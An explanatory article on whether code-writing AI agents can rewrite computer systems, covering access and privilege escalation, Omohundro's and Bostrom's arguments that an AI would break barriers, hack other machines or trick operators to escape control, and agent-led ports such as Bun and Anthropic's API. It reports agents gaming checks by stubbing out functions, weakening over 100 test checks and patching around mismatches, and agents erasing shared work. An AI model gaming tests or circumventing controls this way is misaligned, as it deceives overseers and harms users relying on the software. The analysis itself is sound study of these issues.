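# Could an AI that writes code rewrite any computer system it can access?

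## What does it mean to access a computer system, and what does it mean to rewrite one?

An AI that writes software can sometimes change the computer it runs on, or other computers it reaches over a network. How far this ability extends is a question in computer security and in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Banks, phones, hospitals and power stations all depend on software, so an AI that could replace any software it reached would have power over all of them.

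The systems in question are agents, AI models that run in a loop with tools so that they can read files, run commands and act on the results. A chatbot that only returns text can also write a program, but a person has to save and run it. An agent can save and run the program itself, so it matters which computer it is working on and what it is allowed to do there.

### What there is to rewrite

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A processor cannot run C directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which contains the machine instructions that the processor runs. With Python, a program called an interpreter reads the source code and carries it out. Companies often sell only the binary, so a computer's owner may have hundreds of programs but the source code for almost none of them.

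Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device or controls its hardware. A laptop has firmware that runs before Windows or Linux does, and its disk and network card have their own. A computer system also has configuration, which is the settings a program reads that control how it behaves, and data, such as customer records, photographs and payslips.

Rewriting a program ordinarily means writing new source code for it and building a new binary. A port is a rewrite in another language that is meant to keep the program's behaviour. But someone who wants a machine to behave differently may not need to change any program. Changing one line of configuration can give a whole office access to a private folder. Changing an account number in a payroll table can send a salary to the wrong person, even though every instruction on the machine stays the same.

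New source code changes nothing by itself. Someone has to compile it, replace the old binary with the new one and restart the program, because a copy that is already running usually keeps using the old instructions in memory. Software also can't change a few parts of the machine, such as the processor's circuits and any code permanently fixed into the chips at the factory.

### Four kinds of access to one server

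The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and enforces permissions, which are the system's rules about what a user or program may read, change or run. When an employee opens a document, the word processor sends a request to the kernel rather than reading the disk directly. The kernel checks whether the account running the word processor has permission to read the file, then returns either the contents or an error. An agent's requests go through the same check, so an agent started from the employee's account has the employee's permissions, however capable the model behind it is. On Unix-like machines, which include Linux servers and Macs, an account called root is allowed to change almost everything.

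Suppose an accounting firm keeps a single Linux server in a cupboard. The server hosts the firm's website, stores staff files and runs payroll. Four parties could each say they have access to it.

| Party | Can read | Can change | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor to the website | The public pages | Only what the site accepts, such as a message in the enquiry form | No program of their own; they can only send input to the website's programs |
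| Employee with an ordinary account | Their own files, the shared folders and most installed programs | Their own files and the shared documents | Installed programs, and usually programs they have written themselves, with the employee's permissions |
| Administrator with root | Almost everything on the machine | Almost everything, including the kernel, the payroll program and other people's accounts | Almost any program, with root's permissions |
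| Someone holding the machine, without a password | The whole disk if nobody encrypted it, otherwise very little | The entire contents of the disk, by erasing or swapping it | Any operating system that the firmware will start |

A party in the table cannot always do everything that the party above it can. A thief who steals the server with an encrypted disk can wipe it and install new software throughout, which is the most thorough rewrite anyone in the table could carry out, but still cannot read the payslips. The administrator can read all of them while the machine is running. The employee can probably copy the payroll program and alter the copy, but cannot put the altered copy where the server will use it. Saying that an AI "has access" to a system therefore means little without specifying which of these positions it is in.

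The table shows what the rules allow, but software does not always enforce its rules correctly. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security writer Bruce Schneier says that modern applications generally have hundreds if not thousands of bugs. Most are so obscure that nobody encounters them in normal use, but some create security holes.

Such a hole is called a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who maintain the software don't know about, so no patch exists.

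At the accounting firm, a flaw in the enquiry form might let a visitor run commands on the server. The visitor would then have the permissions of the account that runs the website, which are few on a well-kept server. To reach the payroll, the visitor would need something more, perhaps a second flaw, in the kernel, that lets the website's account gain root access. Gaining greater permissions in this way is called privilege escalation. By exploiting both flaws, the visitor would get the administrator's powers without anyone at the firm having granted them any access.

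### The claim that barriers are only problems to solve

The best-known argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would look for such a route, whether or not it could always find one, comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

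Omohundro's reasoning starts from a system that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. Better algorithms would help with nearly any goal, so the system has a reason to improve its own code. If its designers block access to that code, the block is an obstacle to the goal, and the system will go to great lengths to remove it if the payoff is large enough. It might alter the software that executes its code or, if that failed, persuade or trick a human operator into making the change. He expected an arms race of measures and countermeasures.

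He was blunter in a conference talk about the paper, which he published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He said that a system with a reason to modify itself "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He applied this to other machines as well as the system's own code. In his example, a chess-playing robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers were very careful, because more resources would help it play chess, as they would help with almost any other goal.

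In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI far beyond human ability might take control of the world. He names hacking as one of six "cognitive superpowers". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) lists the others as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure and to escape human control. The summary also notes that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

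An AI with hacking skill of that order would outmatch the world's defenders more or less by definition. Whether any particular AI has such skill, or will have it, is an empirical question. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted a more basic assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

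Omohundro's argument is mainly about motive. *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment of the paper, divides its thesis into a weaker claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a stronger one, that it very likely would. The assessment finds strong evidence for the weaker claim. But even the stronger claim would not show that a system can get past a barrier, because it could have every reason to try and still fail.

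Omohundro relies mostly on examples to show how a system could succeed. He suggested that a system given an aversion to changing its own code might build a second system to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old and make its changes there. Both seem plausible, and both would give the system the effect of a rewrite while leaving the protected code unchanged. A restriction on rewriting can therefore hold and still not achieve what its designers wanted. But both examples assume that the system can already create and run new programs, which the employee in the accounting firm can usually do and the visitor to the website cannot.

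### What a general-purpose computer makes possible

The strong claim is partly true, because a general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, provided the program is written in the machine's own instructions or translated into them. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next, regardless of what the program does. A server that runs payroll could also play chess with no change to its circuits. Alan Turing worked out the principle in 1936, when he described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine.

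It follows that nothing in the nature of computers prevents an AI, or a person, from writing any ordinary program. A binary is a string of bits, and a one-megabyte binary has 8 million of them, so there are $2^{8,000,000}$ possible binaries of that size. If an ideal replacement for the payroll program fits in a megabyte, it is one of these. Turing's work also implies that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and many programs that could exist would run too slowly to be useful. Office software rarely comes near these limits.

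Still, knowing that the right program exists is of limited use. The number $2^{8,000,000}$ has about 2.4 million digits, so nobody will find the right binary by trying candidates one after another. Whoever writes the program has to know what it is for. Universality also doesn't determine whose memory the program ends up in.

### Permission, understanding, correctness and a way to run

To rewrite a computer system, an agent needs permission to change it, an understanding of it, a correct replacement, and a way to get the replacement running. Writing the replacement is not enough. Suppose an agent working from an ordinary employee's account writes a flawless new payroll program and saves it in the employee's folder. The server will still pay everyone with the old program, because the employee's account doesn't have permission to replace that program and the server isn't configured to run the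 new one.

The most familiar requirement is permission. The agent needs an account that is allowed to make the change, or an exploit that produces the same effect without permission.

Understanding means knowing what the old system does and what depends on it, including whatever nobody wrote down. Benthall's paper bears on this, although he wrote it against Bostrom's idea that an AI might improve its own intelligence explosively. He treats hacking as partly a matter of prediction about computer networks, and he models prediction with Bayes' rule:

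$$P(H|D) = \frac{P(D|H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis, for instance that the payroll program rounds tax down to the nearest penny, and $D$ is the data observed so far. The rule gives the probability of the hypothesis given the data. A system can do this calculation more accurately, until it is exact, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its starting estimate, $P(H)$, by intelligence alone, because in this model whatever it learns about the world comes in as data. The remaining way to improve its conclusions is to collect more data, which Benthall points out requires interacting with whatever it is studying.

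The argument seems right, but how much it limits an agent depends on what the agent can access, and Benthall himself allows that the difficulty of getting data depends on the environment. In software, data is often easy to get. An agent that can read the payroll program's source code and run it ten thousand times on invented employees has much of the data it needs. If the agent can see only the firm's public web pages, it has hardly any of that data and can't get the rest by reasoning harder.

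The replacement must also be correct. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) observed that an AI needs formal rules, a stated goal and feedback before it can begin to optimise a problem. Chess has all three. Programming has exact rules and often quick feedback, since crashes are easy to see, but the goal is harder to state completely. For example, "pay everyone correctly" may include a special case that someone added years ago for one employee on long-term leave. A replacement that omits it will run without errors but pay the wrong amount. In software testing, an oracle is any check that can determine whether a program's output is right. Formal verification is more demanding because it requires a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise written specification. The proof covers only what the specification contains, so it will not reveal that the specification left out the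 special case.

Last, the new code has to run, and permission to change files does not guarantee that it will. Many manufacturers use code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a device can reject code the manufacturer did not approve. An administrator with root on the accounting firm's server might write new firmware for its network card and find that the card rejects it.

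Someone can meet almost any combination of the four requirements without meeting the rest. A visitor to the firm's website may know its web server software thoroughly, because the source code of many web servers is public, and may have written a correct improvement to it, but have no way to install it on the firm's machine. The thief with the encrypted disk can install a whole new system but doesn't know what the old one did. The administrator is free to replace the payroll program and restart it, but could still be unable to rewrite it if its author left the firm years ago and nobody there knows everything a replacement would have to do.

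## How large a program can an AI rewrite when it has the source code and permission?

An owner who hands over a program's source code and asks for a rewrite gives the AI permission to change the program and a way to get the new version running, which are two of the four requirements. The code provides much of the third, an understanding of the old program, because it records what the program does, including special cases that everyone has forgotten. The AI must still write a correct replacement. In May 2026, an engineer with the source code and permission used agents to port a program of more than half a million lines in 11 days.

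Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript and includes tools for testing and packaging it. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in a language called Zig, and his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes its move to another language, Rust. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the port, and he has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

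Sumner left Zig because of a long run of crashes and memory leaks. A Zig programmer has to specify when the program should release each piece of memory it uses. If the programmer forgets, the program slowly fills the machine's memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he thought rewriting it by hand would stop all other work for a year.

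### How agents port a large program

Before having Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how each common pattern in the existing Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. Other agents then went through every field of every data structure, worked out how long its memory had to stay valid, and recorded the answers in a table. This preparation mattered because dozens of agents were about to translate different files without seeing one another's choices, and if two of them had settled the same question differently, their files would not have fit together.

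Sumner then ran a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for places where it departed from the original or the guide, and a fourth applied their corrections. Sumner kept this division of labour throughout. The reviewing agents did not have the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that new code that compiled and looked plausible would free a piece of memory while another component was still using it.

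The full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one working copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or erased everyone's unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and split the work among four copies, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the new program worked yet.

Getting the code to compile was a separate stage. Once the agents had sorted it into about a hundred parts, the compiler reported roughly 16,000 errors. Sumner's system saved the errors to files, grouped them, and gave each group to an agent. Most errors each involved only a small area of code, so an agent could fix one without knowing much about the rest of Bun. This is largely why the method works on programs far too long for a model to read at once.

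Some agents, told to make everything compile, replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

When Bun finally compiled, it crashed on startup. The agents fixed the startup crash, then the commands, then the failures in Bun's test suite, a collection of small programs that check its behaviour. Each failing test became a task, with the error message attached. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026 the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the Rust code into the main version of the project. On Linux alone the suite made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner says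 nobody deleted or skipped a test to make the suite pass.

He was the only engineer directing the port, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and looked for recurring mistakes. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it rather than correcting the code by hand.

### What the Bun port cost, and what it broke

The work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or around 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year. The comparison probably favors the agents somewhat, because it leaves out his own time and the team's work after the merge, including 11 rounds of AI security review. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a thread on a Zig forum, objected that the money had not bought a finished rewrite. Bun had a close imitation of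 its old Zig code that somebody still had to clean up, the commenter argued, while a traditional rewrite would have produced code written the way Rust programmers write it.

Sumner deliberately made the Rust version resemble the Zig one so that anyone who knew the Zig code could find their way around, and reviewers could compare the two side by side. But the resemblance also caused most of the 19 regressions (new faults in things that used to work) that the team had found and fixed by July.

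In one of them, a line of Zig checked an assumption and, as part of the check, added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost identical, but the compiler keeps that kind of Rust check only in the version of a program that developers use for testing. It removes the check, and everything inside it, from the version that users receive. In that version, the file was never added to the list, so a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them broke in some projects, even though it worked in the test version.

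Another regression came from a temporary number that an agent put in and nobody replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. After packaging the same small project 2,000 times, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. The release notes for Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, give a total of over 2,900 fixed issues. That total covers everything since version 1.3.0, which came out well before the port, so most of it isn't evidence about the rewrite.

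### Andrew Kelley's criticism

The day after Sumner published his account, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, answered it in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). His strongest objection was to the tests Sumner had relied on to justify merging a million lines of code that people had mostly not read. Kelley asked why those tests should be good enough for the Rust version when they had missed the many bugs in the Zig version that made Sumner want to leave Zig.

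The 19 regressions show that he had a point, because the test suite missed all of them. But Sumner had not claimed that it would catch everything. He wrote that a change of this size was bound to cause some regressions, and he also relied on the AI reviewers and his own reading. A port only has to be about as good as the program it replaces. Many of the old bugs were memory mistakes that the Rust compiler would have rejected, so tests were less necessary for catching them in the new code.

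How much less depends on the parts of the program where Rust's protection is off. Rust programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe", which lets them do things the compiler cannot check. In July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks, many of them calls into components written in C or C++. According to the blog post *Rust on My Bun*, someone complained after the merge that the code failed basic checks with Miri, which looks for memory errors in Rust, and that there were errors even in code marked as safe. Sumner reported that by July the team was running Miri on a growing part of the program.

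Kelley also thought that Sumner credited Rust with improvements that had other causes. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2% to 5% to a technique that optimises code across component boundaries, and Kelley replied that Zig had always offered that technique. Sumner had also reported that Bun's binary shrank by about a fifth on Linux and Windows, and Kelley said the engineering behind this had nothing to do with the language. Kelley seems mostly right about this. Sumner attributes 6.8 of the 18 megabytes saved on Linux to the initial port, and says even that saving was largely because Bun had overused one Zig feature. In the released version, the macOS binaries were about a megabyte larger than before.

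Kelley also noticed that Sumner gave no build times for Bun in Rust. The Zig compiler, a program of about 600,000 lines, takes Kelley 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds to rebuild after an edit.

Sumner publicly answered a narrower accusation about fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what makes it fail. His account said the Bun team fuzzed the Zig version continuously, but Kelley wrote that the team had told him they did no fuzzing. Sumner's reply linked to the code his team had added in November 2025 to connect a fuzzing tool to Bun. Both men may be right, since their regular calls ended at about that time.

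Most of this dispute is about whether Bun should have moved to Rust. Kelley's alternative was to spend more engineering time finding bugs in the Zig code. He conceded that agents could do the port, admitting that he hadn't thought the technology was ready.

### Smaller steps at Ladybird and GitHub

Andreas Kling, the founder of the web browser Ladybird, controlled his agents much more closely. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026) describes how he used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. He chose the part that turns the text of a JavaScript program into bytecode, a compact list of instructions that the rest of the engine carries out.

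Kling decided what to port and in what order, and he steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. They produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, work he thought would have taken him several months by hand. Sumner's agents sometimes wrote more than that in a single hour. But Kling could set a stricter standard because his component does little but turn text into bytecode. He required the new version's bytecode to match the old version's byte for byte, and it did across 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, with no regressions. He then browsed the web with both versions running on every page and checked that their bytecode still matched.

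In June 2026, Kling wrote that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must be the ones who decide the changes belong there and who answer for the consequences (quoted in Willison, 2026).

GitHub has also moved part of a program to Rust. In August 2026, it announced that Copilot CLI, its coding agent for the command line, was significantly faster now that it ran on a Rust runtime, the part that does the work behind the interface (GitHub, 2026). The interface itself stayed in TypeScript, another programming language. A program can therefore change languages one part at a time, whether a person or an AI writes the new code.

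### Porting an old program and building a new one

Unlike a new project, a port starts with a working program that shows what the new code should do in almost any situation and provides an architecture known to work. Engineers can also use the old program as a test oracle by giving both programs the same input and checking whether the outputs match.

The web browser FastRender was built without that help. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, set a large group of agents to build it from scratch. In about a week they produced more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display some real pages. It also used existing components that the agents did not write, including parsers for HTML and CSS, the languages of web pages, from an independent browser engine called Servo. A Servo maintainer who read the code thought that what the agents had added around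 those components was badly designed and could never support a real browser.

FastRender was about as long as the Rust version of Bun, so the number of lines an AI can write is a poor guide to the size of program it can build well. Sumner's agents copied the design that people had worked out for Bun over five years, so they didn't have to invent one.

The software entrepreneur Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people who dismiss the Bun port for this reason underrate it. In his view, anyone who can direct an AI properly and build a system for verifying its output can have it refine a complex program until it works. That seems plausible for a port, where the old program provides most of the verification. For a new browser, somebody would first have to write checks for everything a browser should do. Those checks would also be a poor test of whether the code could grow, which was the Servo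 maintainer's main complaint.

### How typical are these successes?

Successes like Bun and Ladybird show that such ports are possible, but not how often an attempt succeeds. The engineers chose which programs to port, and people write about failed ports less often. Sumner began his port as a week-long experiment that he didn't expect to work. If it had failed, he would probably have gone back to fixing bugs in Zig, and few people would have heard about it.

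Research that applies one method to many projects is better evidence on that question. In a 2026 study of DepTrans, a system that translates C into Rust, 7 of 15 projects from the technology company Huawei became buildable. If those projects were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 70%. Buildable means only that the compiler accepts the whole project. When Bun reached that stage, it still crashed on starting, and hundreds of its test files had yet to pass.

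The model and the budget both matter in explaining the difference between the study and the Bun port. Size doesn't explain it, since Bun is larger than most programs anyone would think of porting. Sumner had early access to one of the strongest models available. His agents read about 78 billion tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Most of this was the same text read again, partly because two reviewers examined every change. A team with a hundredth of the money would have had to drop most of that checking or use a cheaper model.

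It was unusually lucky that Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, because the same tests worked unchanged on the Zig and Rust versions. If they had written the tests in Zig, the agents would have had to translate those too, and a failure could then have meant a mistake in either the program or the test. Many older programs have few tests of any kind.

Human guidance may matter as much as any of these. Without Sumner's correction, the agents that emptied out troublesome functions would have produced a version of Bun that compiled but did very little. A study that checked only whether projects build would have recorded it as a success. Sumner noticed the problem because he was reading the output, and he could tell it was wrong because he had worked on Bun for five years.

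### Replacing a program while people are using it

Sumner translated everything at once because, in his experience, a gradual rewrite fills a program with temporary code that connects the old and new parts and has to be removed later. Kling accepted that drawback. His new Rust code works alongside the existing C++ through fixed interfaces, and the C++ version of the component stayed in place after the port in case the new one failed. Ladybird made the Rust version the default in February 2026 (Ladybird, 2026). The project reported that it moved its style and layout code to Rust in July and its CSS parsing and page-painting code in August, and the browser remained usable throughout.

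Even Bun's Rust port reached users in stages. Sumner merged the code in May, and Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code on 17 June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in the binary of his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the port was already running on a great many machines. According to Willison, the stable release followed on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. That wait was about nine times as long as the port itself had taken.

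An online service needs more care, because customers expect it to be always available and it often holds constantly changing data. Engineers usually run the new version alongside the old one, send it copies of real requests, and compare the two sets of responses while customers still receive the old version's. Once the responses have matched for long enough, engineers send a small share of customers' requests to the new version, then a larger one. They keep the old version ready to take over again until they no longer expect to need it.

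Running the old and new programs side by side works best for requests that only read data. If the accounting firm let both payroll programs send payments, it would pay everyone twice. Instead, it could have the new program calculate March's salaries without sending anything, pay the staff from the old program, and investigate every payslip on which the two disagree. An agent could do most of that investigation, but someone at the firm would have to decide which program was right about some payslips, because the old program may have been making a mistake for years.

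## How can anyone know that a rewritten system still does what the old one did?

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude through Anthropic's Messages API. The API ran on Python until 2026, when Anthropic moved it to Rust. Traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024, and a Rust version would need much less processor time for each request. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But Anthropic didn't move public traffic to the new code until September, because it spent the preceding months checking whether the new code behaved like the old.

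In April the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests. On real traffic, only about a quarter of the inputs that the team compared gave the same result in both versions, according to *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* on the French technology site menow.fr. The tests were part of the problem. Bun's tests had worked unchanged on its old and new versions, but here Claude had ported the tests along with the program and weakened more than 100 of their checks. A weakened check might confirm only that a reply contains a word count, when the original confirmed that the count was right, so a program that counts incorrectly could still pass.

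Even with sound tests, 98% and a quarter are compatible. Suppose, purely as an illustration and not as Anthropic's diagnosis, that every request passes through 69 steps. The new version handles each step as the old one did 98% of the time, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The share of requests that match at every step is then

$$0.98^{69} \approx 0.25$$

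On the same assumptions, 99.9% of requests would match only if each step differed on no more than about one request in 69,000. But the mismatches may have had a simpler cause. A single missing detail that affects three quarters of requests would also leave a quarter matching, and one correction would fix it.

Anthropic explains the difficulty using Sudoku, where filling in the grid can take an hour but checking it takes a minute. Porting a program with good tests is similar, and agents do it well. With a live service, Anthropic found that checking the new version was harder than writing it, because customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers and nobody wrote down as correct behaviour.

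### How Anthropic compared the two versions

The engineers sent real requests through the Python and Rust versions side by side and compared the results at each stage of processing. They ran Claude once and replayed its output through the new version, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time even when the software works correctly. Any remaining difference had to come from the code that prepares a request for the model or the code that packages the reply.

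Claude agents investigated the mismatches in an isolated environment and proposed corrections. An engineer reviewed each correction, and the team compared the traffic again to see whether the mismatch was gone. Later agents received the lessons from earlier reviews. The Russian article *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026) describes a case in which the new version lacked a tool's description, and an agent made the results match by copying the missing text into the project's files. The engineer rejected the change as a temporary workaround. The copy would have passed the comparison, but presumably only until someone edited the original.

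This helps explain why the code took a week to write and months to check. A person had to judge every correction, and rare differences take time to appear. If one request in ten million triggers a fault, engineers have to compare an average of ten million requests to see it once.

Anthropic, which sells the agents that did the work, reports that the Rust version uses about 70% less processor time per request and that the median wait for the first part of a reply in Claude Code is about 20% shorter. menow.fr points out that the first figure covers a single region and the second a fairly short period. Anthropic's figures for April are more persuasive, because a company has little reason to invent a 25% match rate for its own product.

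### No program can check every pair of programs

A short proof shows that no checker can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the new one always behaves like the old one.

Suppose that such a checker existed and always gave the right answer in a finite time. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and write two small programs:

- $A$ ignores its own input, runs $M$ on $w$, and then prints 0.
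- $B$ ignores its own input and prints 0 immediately.

If $M$ eventually stops when it runs on $w$, then $A$ always prints 0, as $B$ does, so the two are equivalent. If $M$ runs forever, $A$ never prints anything, so they are not equivalent. The checker's answer about $A$ and $B$ would therefore reveal whether $M$ stops on $w$. This would work for every $M$ and $w$, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing's work implies that no program can do that, so the checker can't exist.

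The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can decide for every program whether it has that property. "Computes exactly what the old payroll program computes" is such a property, so even a checker designed with knowledge of the old program can't judge every possible replacement.

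The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so in principle someone could check every case, but this is rarely practical. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

None of this prevents anyone from proving that two particular programs are equivalent. Rice's theorem rules out one method that succeeds on every pair, but a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" doesn't contradict it. Suppose an old program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, and its replacement calculates $n(n+1)/2$. The two agree when $n = 1$. If they agree for some $n$, then adding the next number to the total gives

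$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

which is what the replacement calculates for $n+1$. They therefore agree for every $n$, and nobody had to run either of them.

This proof is sound for whole numbers of any size, but computers often store whole numbers in a 32-bit format with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The product $n(n+1)$ is too large for that format once $n$ reaches 46,341, although the total still fits until $n$ passes 65,535. For the 19,195 values of $n$ in between, the old program gives the right total and the new one overflows, so the proof does not cover the programs as they run in that format.

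These limits apply to human programmers as much as to AI. They also had little to do with why Anthropic needed months, because its engineers were looking for ordinary mistakes, which they could recognise once they saw them.

### Tests that the agents cannot change

Tests are the weakest of the usual checks, since each covers one situation that somebody thought of. They are even weaker if an agent can edit them, because it can get a failing test to pass by making it less strict.

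Habibi, Wu and colleagues designed the porting system in *CodeMeepo* (2026) around this danger, mostly while working at Microsoft. They accept that nobody can check equivalence in general, so they require three things instead. The new program must build, it must pass tests that someone else finalized before the port began, and every component of the old program that is being ported must have a working counterpart. The instructions forbid the agents to edit the tests, which serve as the oracle for correct behavior.

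CodeMeepo divides a port into milestones. One agent writes the code for a milestone, and another runs the tests for that milestone and all earlier ones. The writing agent receives a count of failures and a diagnosis, but not the tests themselves, so it has less opportunity to write code designed only to pass them. An ordinary program, rather than a model, decides when the work is finished by applying fixed rules to the agents' reports. An agent therefore can't end the job by declaring it done, although a mistaken report could still cause the program to decide wrongly.

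The team tried this on nine programs and scored the results with clean copies of the tests. CodeMeepo's ports passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests. ReCodeAgent, an earlier system of cooperating agents, used the same model, and its ports passed 1,129. The widest gap was on a program of 15,554 lines that manages the optical plugs in network switches. It runs constantly in the background and depends on three databases and the switch maker's own software. CodeMeepo's port passed all 105 tests for this program, ReCodeAgent's passed 53, and a single coding agent's passed 27.

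The comparison was uneven. Habibi and colleagues built their own version of ReCodeAgent and wrote the 105 tests themselves. CodeMeepo also uses the fixed tests to guide its work throughout, whereas ReCodeAgent checks its work mainly against tests that it translates or writes. Still, the result is relevant here because, with the same model, agents that repeatedly checked their work against fixed outside tests produced better ports than agents that relied mostly on their own.

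The new version of the switch program passed all 105 tests, but when another agent compared its source code with the old program's, it found four missing behaviours that none of the tests covered. For example, the old program waited at start-up until the switch's ports were configured. CodeMeepo then added the missing behaviours.

Engineers can also test the tests by checking that they pass on the old program and fail on a deliberately broken copy. Anthropic recommends this in a guide to large ports, which the Japanese news site @IT summarises in *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話* (2026). It also recommends having separate agents look for checks that became weaker in translation. A test that passes on a broken program is useless, and this method finds it in minutes, but it can't reveal that a test is missing for a kind of breakage nobody tried, such as those behind the 19 regressions in Bun.

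### How much matching traffic proves

Comparing the two systems on real inputs is a stronger check, because nobody has to think of the situations or work out the right answers in advance. It can also be used when there are no suitable tests. Mike Krieger, who co-leads an experimental products group at Anthropic, moved one of the company's internal tools from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend in June 2026. He had no test suite that would work on both versions. According to @IT, he made seven realistic scenarios, treated every change in behaviour as a fault to fix, and finally compared the output of every command with that of the Python original.

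Statistics gives a rough idea of what such a comparison is worth. If the two versions differ on a proportion $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen requests all match is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the old and new systems' answers match on all of a million requests, engineers can be about 95% confident that the systems differ on fewer than three requests in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still get up to 3,000 of them wrong.

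A small system is harder to check this way. If the accounting firm has 40 employees and both payroll programs agree on all 40 payslips for March, the same calculation rules out only error rates above about 7%. Repeating the comparison in April adds less than it seems to, because most employees' pay will be the same. A rule that applies only at the end of the tax year won't be tested until then.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but an attacker sends requests that ordinary customers never would. Two versions could respond identically to a year of normal traffic even though only the new one has a vulnerability, so engineers have to look for vulnerabilities separately.

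### Replacing one part at a time

With stepwise replacement, engineers make these comparisons around one small part of a program before moving on to the next. If a difference appears after they replace a single command, they know roughly where to look. They can also catch two mistakes that cancel out in the final result, which a comparison of the whole program would miss.

Julien Danjou describes a port of this kind in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*. His team at Mergify moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, in more than 40 separate changes, with a model writing most of the code. Danjou admits that he can roughly follow Rust but can't write it, so his reading of the new code gives limited protection against mistakes. He relies on keeping the behaviour and tests the same throughout.

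LiteLLM, software that passes requests on to different companies' AI models, lets its users switch to new Rust code one model at a time. The old Python code still checks who is making each request. It also takes over if the Rust code produces an error, according to LiteLLM's documentation. This makes a trial fairly safe, but a wrong answer in the right format doesn't trigger the fallback, so it reaches the customer.

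The checks around each part have to stay fixed while the parts change. If a team relaxes one small check at each of 40 steps because the difference seems harmless each time, the final program differs from the original in 40 ways. Older rewrites often ended up in a similar position. Anthropic recalls projects in which a company maintained two versions for years, reached 90% agreement, and had a worse problem than it started with.

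### What AI systems can now prove about software

Formal verification is the strongest check because a proof can cover every input. It used to be too expensive for most software because experts could spend years on a single system, but AI has quickly changed that.

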